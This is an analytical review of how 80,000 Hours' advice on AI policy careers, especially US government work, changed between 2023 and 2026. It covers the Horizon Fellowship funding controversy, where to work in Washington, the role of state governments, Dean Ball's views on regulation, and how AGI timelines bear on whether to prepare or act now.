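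80,000 Hours thought government jobs outside the US generally had less impact in expectation. It considered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the three leading companies, and the US had authority over all three and over important parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours made a partial exception for China, which it covered in a separate review. Many readers could not work in the US government, though, since the key national security jobs require citizenship and other important ones at least heavily favour it. 80,000 Hours suggested that people from eligible countries enter the annual US green card lottery, because entering takes little effort.

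80,000 Hours still saw work in other countries as complementary. Senior British officials had shown interest in reducing extreme risks from AI, and in 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to advance safety research. 80,000 Hours hoped that Britain might encourage the US to regulate AI by showing how regulation could work. This argument depends on American officials paying attention. A simpler argument is that any fairly rich country can pay for safety research, and the people building the most powerful systems can use the results wherever they are.

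Wiblin made the same point about Sweden in the Collins interview, saying that it has little power over OpenAI but could fund research as well as almost anyone if it was willing to pay people abroad. Collins welcomed the £100 million that Britain had set aside, but said its value would depend on how well officials spent it. He added that London's technology companies and government are a Tube ride apart, so Britain may find it easier to bring them together.

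The argument for EU roles relies on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond its borders. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and it may find it cheaper to run one system worldwide than to build a second version for everyone else. 80,000 Hours cited the EU's data protection law, which has affected how companies behave far outside Europe, and research into whether the EU's AI rules would have the same effect. An official in Brussels might then influence American companies without help from the US government. The effect would be weaker if companies could easily keep a model out of Europe or make a separate European version.

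It also matters which rules spread. Collins, who had worked with the EU on AI while in the White House, said that its AI Act was overwhelmingly about everyday problems from present or near-future systems and had almost nothing on controlling superintelligent ones. The Act was still a draft with thousands of proposed amendments, and he did not claim to have read them all. If his description was right, copying the Act worldwide would have done little about the risks that most concern 80,000 Hours.

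80,000 Hours said much less about how to enter these governments than about Washington. For Britain, it referred readers to its older reviews of party politics and of policy jobs in government, and Brundage's 2017 guide had already suggested the Fast Stream. 80,000 Hours objected to entry-level agency jobs in the US because promotion is slow. The same objection would apply in London or Brussels if promotion is as slow there, unless the junior job already involves AI.

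### The dispute over Horizon fellows

Collins recommended the Horizon Fellowship, among other programmes, to technical people who wanted to try working in Washington. The nonprofit that runs it, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training and then pays for them to work in a government office or think tank for one or two years. Politico published an investigation into its fellows the same month.

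*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped draw up plans for licensing AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows' network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

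Lazzaro described this influence as covert, which seems too strong. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* was a public call for applicants, and it named executive branch and congressional offices as possible hosts. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the 15 fellows and their placements. Five worked in government and the rest in think tanks and other outside organisations. The programme cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including training and grants to some of the hosts.

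Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had helped start the fellowship but left him to run it. He also said that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of the companies.

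These answers address the charge that a donor tells fellows what to do. A donor can also affect policy without giving instructions, by paying to make one kind of expert available. Whether that happened depends on who applies, whom Horizon selects and what they believe, and the evidence on this is thin. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a person close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for ideology. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

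Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was blunter. The Washington Examiner quoted his complaint that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might help write the laws that would govern it. His complaint treats Open Philanthropy as part of the industry. The foundation had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but it worries about catastrophe and so may want stricter rules than AI companies do. The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill on chip exports. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the case shows that the fellow had access to his office but does not show that the fellow influenced the bill.

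80,000 Hours shares a funder with Horizon. It named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder in a footnote to *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, published in August 2024. Open Philanthropy also paid for Horizon's first fellows and gave it launch grants, and the Washington Examiner reported a further $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna. 80,000 Hours recommends both Horizon's fellowship and its free website of career guides. It may be right to do so. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supporter's profile, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. But a recommendation from 80,000 Hours is not an independent check on Horizon, and applicants would do well to ask former fellows and host offices too. When Wiblin advertised jobs at Open Philanthropy on the Collins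 episode, he disclosed the funding and similarly told listeners not to rely completely on any one source.

### Governance moves to first place, August 2024

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths, above technical research on AI safety. This was not a sharp break from 2021, when it already considered the two equally important and governance more neglected.

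Some of its reasons concerned opportunities. 80,000 Hours saw a particularly large increase in governance jobs, and governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier. Governance was still less developed than technical safety research. Experts were increasingly excited about "technical AI governance", in which people with technical skills help design policy, such as on access to computing power or tests for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours also knew of many technically talented people who had chosen governance because they thought they could achieve more there. Their choices are weak support, since some of them may have been following advice from 80,000 Hours or its friends, and each person who moves makes governance a little less neglected.

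Its other reasons concerned the need for the work. AI companies were clearly pushing back against policies meant to reduce risk, so sensible policies might need more advocates. Governance jobs inside those companies had also turned out to matter for how the technology developed. As progress sped up and competition grew, people might have to make deliberate decisions about AI development to give safety researchers more time. Even if the researchers succeeded, rules would probably be needed to ensure that every developer used their methods. Governance could also help with other dangers, including catastrophic misuse, lasting totalitarian rule and the suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these made up most of the possible bad outcomes.

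Governance in the new ranking included work at companies and research organisations, so the ranking did not put government jobs in particular first. 80,000 Hours said that technical safety research would still easily be the best option for many people who were a good fit for it.

In the same update, 80,000 Hours was wary of jobs at AI companies. It now saw "a very real danger" that most of these jobs would speed up progress before adequate safeguards were in place. Yet the July 2023 version of a separate article, *Working in US AI policy*, had generally recommended a policy job at an AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. The experts 80,000 Hours surveyed disagreed about whether to work at these companies, even when they had similar views of the risks. 80,000 Hours thought jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance were much more likely to be beneficial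 than jobs that mainly made AI more powerful, and it advised readers to judge the particular role and company.

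## Where to work, and how soon, 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI already topped its list of problems, so the decision mainly changed how its staff spent their time. According to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organization would keep older articles online but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

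When 80,000 Hours announced the decision on the EA Forum, it called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms took shape. It also lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

One reader liked the new direction but wanted it to have a separate name, with the original careers service continuing in a leaner form. They argued that smaller projects could not soon replace a trusted service refined over thirteen years. They added that if AI was five years from transforming the world, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Another reader thought 80,000 Hours had narrowed its focus years earlier.

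A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the more pressing decision was what to do with its existing staff and site. The site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. Advice on pandemics and nuclear weapons would stay up, and 80,000 Hours would consider new work on them if it helped AI go well. The staff member conceded that it might lose some of its traditional audience, and that this could even reduce its impact on AI. That is a fair account of the trade-off, but people unsure whether to work on AI are now getting advice from an organisation that has mostly stopped investigating the alternatives.

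Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' page referred to AGI by 2030, and it now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period a probability above one half. The change matters to people entering government because promotion there is slow.

### Choosing between two offices

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, gives five rules of thumb for deciding where to work: build career capital, work backwards from the most important issues, find levers of influence, prepare for policy windows, and consider personal fit. Suppose someone has job offers from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips, and from OSTP, the White House science office.

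A person working backwards starts from the danger they most want to reduce. *The US AI policy landscape* divides the field into inputs to AI (such as computing power), applications (such as military ones) and policy levers (such as export controls and safety testing). Someone who fears that rivalry over AI will lead to war might want to make access to the best chips conditional on good safety practices, and might therefore choose the Bureau. Someone who fears that AI systems will take over might prefer to work on safety evaluations. OSTP would probably suit them better, because it has brought agencies together on evaluation methods.

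The Bureau seems to have the advantage because it can legally block a sale, while OSTP has to persuade the agencies that control money and rules. However, Bureau officials carry out a policy that the White House largely sets. The first Trump administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, Biden extended the controls to whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls. An official who served throughout might have had little say in these changes.

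A policy window could make either office the better place to work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush ordered sanctions on terrorist organisations within 12 days, while Congress took about six weeks to pass the PATRIOT Act. 80,000 Hours thinks the White House is one of the few places in government that could respond to an AI crisis within hours. If the crisis involved chips, though, the White House would want advice from someone who already understood export controls, and the Bureau is a good place to learn about them.

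To judge career capital, 80,000 Hours suggests asking who the person would meet, what they would learn, which skills they would develop and how strong a credential the job would be. OSTP probably offers better contacts and more prestige. The Bureau offers a closer view of how rules work in practice, which White House staff often lack. As for fit, White House jobs suit people who can cope with long hours and constant interruptions, while agency jobs suit those with technical expertise and a tolerance for bureaucracy.

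80,000 Hours doesn't say how much weight each of the five rules should get, so the rules alone can't settle the choice. Few newcomers will have that choice anyway, since most White House staff arrive with years of experience in Congress, agencies or think tanks. For many people, the realistic plan would be to start at the Bureau or somewhere similar and try for OSTP later.

### The places it recommends

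80,000 Hours highlights five White House offices: the White House Office, the Office of Management and Budget, the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Vice President. The Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' spending and regulations, and has done much to shape how the government buys and uses AI. About 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, and only about a tenth are political appointees. The value of credentials there varies by administration. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

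*AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, as well as the intelligence agencies, as places to work. Commerce contains the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Energy oversees laboratories with some of the government's largest supercomputers.

For jobs in Congress, 80,000 Hours generally prefers the Senate to the House, committees to individual members' offices, and the majority party to the minority. It thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which control funding for AI research and agency budgets. These are rough rules, and an influential House member can matter more than a committee.

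### From good ideas to working rules

In the 2026 review, 80,000 Hours argues that a lack of good ideas often holds policy back less than the difficulty of implementation. Officials have to settle the details, resolve disagreements between agencies and word the rules soundly. This view changed the case for working in government considerably, because Brundage in 2017 and 80,000 Hours in 2023 had seen few concrete proposals ready for governments to adopt.

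80,000 Hours uses the opioid epidemic to illustrate the need for better regulation. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. This shows that a law can address a problem that has already changed. It is weaker evidence about implementation, because officials could have carried out the laws perfectly and still missed much of the fentanyl trade.

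Dean Ball gave a closer example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the EU passed a long law that amounted to telling companies to do a good job with AI. When the companies asked what that meant, the EU asked for their views, and the two sides have gone back and forth ever since. Ball blamed policymakers without technical training for treating technical problems as legal ones. California may face a smaller version of this problem. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report major safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where someone has to judge which reports matter.

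80,000 Hours also says that political appointees tend to have more impact than civil servants, because appointees shape strategy while civil servants mostly carry out existing rules. This seems to conflict with the claim that implementation is the harder part, which suggests that the people who carry out rules should matter a great deal. The two views are compatible if appointees make the most important decisions about how to implement a law, or if 80,000 Hours really favors seniority, since it also values senior civil service roles. Even a past political donation can rule someone out of appointments under the other party.

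### The first job

The 2026 review generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. 80,000 Hours had already discouraged entry-level agency jobs in its July 2023 update of *Working in US AI policy*. But the career review from the same year still included the standard track of rising from a junior post, so the site had both pieces of advice.

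In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours told readers not to avoid entry-level jobs merely because they had little to do with AI. Its main example was an internship in Congress, where the intern would mostly answer phones but would also learn how Congress works and meet people. It warned that agency hiring was slow and opaque but did not advise against junior agency jobs in general.

The 2026 advice is therefore narrower than it may sound. 80,000 Hours still favours junior jobs in Congress and at think tanks, fellowships, and campaign work. A strong performer in Congress might go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The review also makes exceptions for fairly senior civil servants and people with a lot of relevant career capital from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours ranked working at an AI company above government in 2023, but now lists it as one of several ways to establish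 expertise.

### Doctorates, states and the Defense Department

80,000 Hours has become less favourable towards doctorates. It once put postgraduate study of advanced AI near the top of its recommended routes. Its 2025 guide said that PhDs generally weren't worth the time for people interested in policy, since they can take more than six years. The guide made exceptions for people who had already started, for shorter British doctorates, and for particular executive branch jobs and research careers. 80,000 Hours' February 2026 summary of the guide, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, advises people to avoid paths with such long prerequisites, especially if they expect key decisions within a few years.

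The 2026 review nevertheless calls PhDs in relevant fields useful in Washington, along with law degrees and policy master's degrees. A doctorate can help someone enter at a higher level, but that doesn't make it worth starting one now. 80,000 Hours could say this more clearly, because a student who reads only the review might conclude that starting a PhD now is worthwhile.

80,000 Hours now rates state governments more highly than it used to. Brundage rated them low in 2017, with exceptions for places such as California. The organization now recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state, where jobs are less competitive and legislatures often move faster than Congress. Large companies may also apply a big state's rules nationwide. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose transparency rules on developers of the most advanced AI.

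Congress can override such laws, however. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. By December 2025, the White House was trying to weaken state AI rules through an executive order that relied on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. 80,000 Hours still thinks federal policy usually offers more potential impact, but state work now seems useful for more than preparing for federal work.

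80,000 Hours became more cautious about the Defense Department between 2025 and 2026. The conclusion of the 2025 guide names Defense as an especially promising option. The 2026 review still lists it among the relevant departments, but warns of "significant potential for harm" and adds that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many jobs there. The department spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, so an official there could have a large effect, good or bad. The guide puts more weight on the size of that effect, and the review on whether it would be good or bad. Neither identifies which Defense jobs are likely to be beneficial.

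### A less secure civil service

Ball said that many federal agencies had cut staff since Trump returned to office but could not use the savings for AI, because AI spending came out of a separate IT budget. The cuts probably mean fewer openings for newcomers, although those who get in may receive more responsibility.

Civil servants also have less protection than the older advice assumed. An executive order of 20 January 2025 revived a plan to make it easier to dismiss career staff in posts that influence policy. In a footnote to its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some analysts say the administration has introduced political vetting into hiring for career posts. Yet in its 2026 review, it still describes civil servants simply as staff who stay across administrations. Stability had been their main advantage over appointees. If it weakens in the policy jobs that matter most for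 AI, people have less reason to spend years climbing the career ranks.

The Presidential Management Fellowship, which both Brundage and 80,000 Hours had recommended, is no longer a route into government. Trump ordered its end in February 2025. The 80,000 Hours review still listed it as a route into the White House in June 2026, but 80,000 Hours had removed it by October. For over a year, a reader could have planned around a programme that was closing or closed. The review warns that specific recommendations age quickly and that nobody should rely on a single source.

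### Dean Ball on when to regulate

Ball was a senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP (Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*) before he spoke to Wiblin (2025) in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*. He thought superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, but opposed most proposals up to then to regulate AI.

Ball's experience had convinced him that the American government is fundamentally reactive, and he thought a democratic government should be. He made an exception for well-defined threats. Quantum computers could break existing encryption, for example, so it made sense for the government to set new encryption standards before such computers existed. AI is much harder to plan for. A system that learns by holding more text in its working memory might need rules similar to today's, while one that constantly rewrites itself could pose quite different risks. He feared that an early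 law would lock in the wrong assumption. He also expected groups such as teachers' unions to try to turn any new safety regulator against AI that threatened their jobs.

Wiblin objected that governments that wait for certainty may act too late, and that passing rules early would let officials learn from their mistakes. Ball's record suggests a compromise. He had opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, but supported SB 53 after talking with SB 1047's supporters and concluding from OpenAI's first reasoning model that AI was advancing quickly. He also favoured measures that would help under almost any forecast, such as transparency and research into how AI models work.

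In the White House, Ball saw officials combine several "95% solutions" and decide how much risk to accept. They rarely looked for complete solutions. He had worked on rules that would require companies selling custom DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. A terrorist could split an order into pieces too short to trigger the screening, so the government would also need to watch for outbreaks and be able to produce vaccines quickly. A newcomer to this work may spend months improving one imperfect safeguard, and its value will depend on safeguards that other people build.

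Ball left the White House partly to write fiction about future institutions. He has since announced that he will build a policy team at OpenAI, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His views on regulation came before that job, but his career shows how quickly people can move between government and the companies it may regulate.

### How much time is left

In the 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours advises people to focus on AI sooner if they expect the key decisions within three to five years. They might choose a short master's degree over a doctorate, apply for a fellowship, or work in Congress, where a bachelor's degree is often enough. But 80,000 Hours still thinks some career capital is worth building unless a person is highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027. It has found that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

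Some forecasters now expect something close to that. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported only slightly shorter timelines.

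Three months later, the group had sharply changed its view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

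An AI could be a superhuman researcher without being AGI, because it might still be unable to do many other jobs. But Lifland and colleagues also expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, so AGI might follow soon afterwards. Someone who shares their view might consider AGI fairly likely by the end of 2027, but 80,000 Hours' exception also requires high confidence. The 2027 forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Some people enter AI policy partly to make a slowdown possible, so the date depends partly on whether they succeed.

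Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the right plan depends on a person's career stage. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three scenarios: AGI around 2028 to 2030, a somewhat slower path in which AI automates AI research in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. Fewer people are prepared for the earliest scenario, so each of them may matter more. But someone who has spent ten years advancing in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd therefore suggests that younger people generally plan for somewhat later dates, while established people, who have less to gain from waiting, can focus on the earliest ones.

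As an invented example, suppose a graduate could do one unit of good by working on AI policy now, or ten units after ten years of preparation. Waiting is better if there is more than a 10% chance that the important decisions will still be open by then. If work now is worth three times as much because so few people are prepared, the chance has to exceed 30%. For an established official who could only double their influence by waiting, it would have to exceed 50%, even without tripling the value of work now.

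This assumes that the ten years go well. If only one entrant in ten reaches an influential post and the rest still achieve one unit, the average after ten years is 1.9 units (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1). Waiting is then worthwhile only if there is at least about a 53% chance that the decisions are still open. If the successful entrant can achieve 100 units instead of 10, the average is 10.9 units and the required chance falls to about 9%. The argument for patience therefore depends heavily on promotion prospects, which 80,000 Hours has estimated only roughly.

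People can act and prepare at the same time. An intern who joined Congress at the start of 2027 might have an influential role by 2029 or 2030. That would be too late for the decisions of 2027, but in time for the period when 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive. A junior civil servant who started on the same day would probably still be far from a senior post by then.

### Evidence that the advice works

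Todd says that people who followed an early call to work on AI, around 2015 or 2016, now often hold senior positions in important nonprofits, safety teams or governments. If this is typical, it supports early preparation. But he gives no numbers, and people who succeeded are easier to remember than those who left or never found a job.

His most detailed example is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and joined Britain's Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI policy. She became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career shows that someone without an AI background can become prominent in the field, but not how often that happens or which government decisions changed as a result.

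A biography of Todd published by the Hoover Institution credits 80,000 Hours with helping more than 3,000 people find careers working on the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours itself says only that a similar number of people report significantly changing their plans. Neither figure separates government jobs from other careers. To find out whether its government advice works, 80,000 Hours would need to follow the people who tried it, including those who failed to get in, and ask what they would otherwise have done and which decisions they changed.
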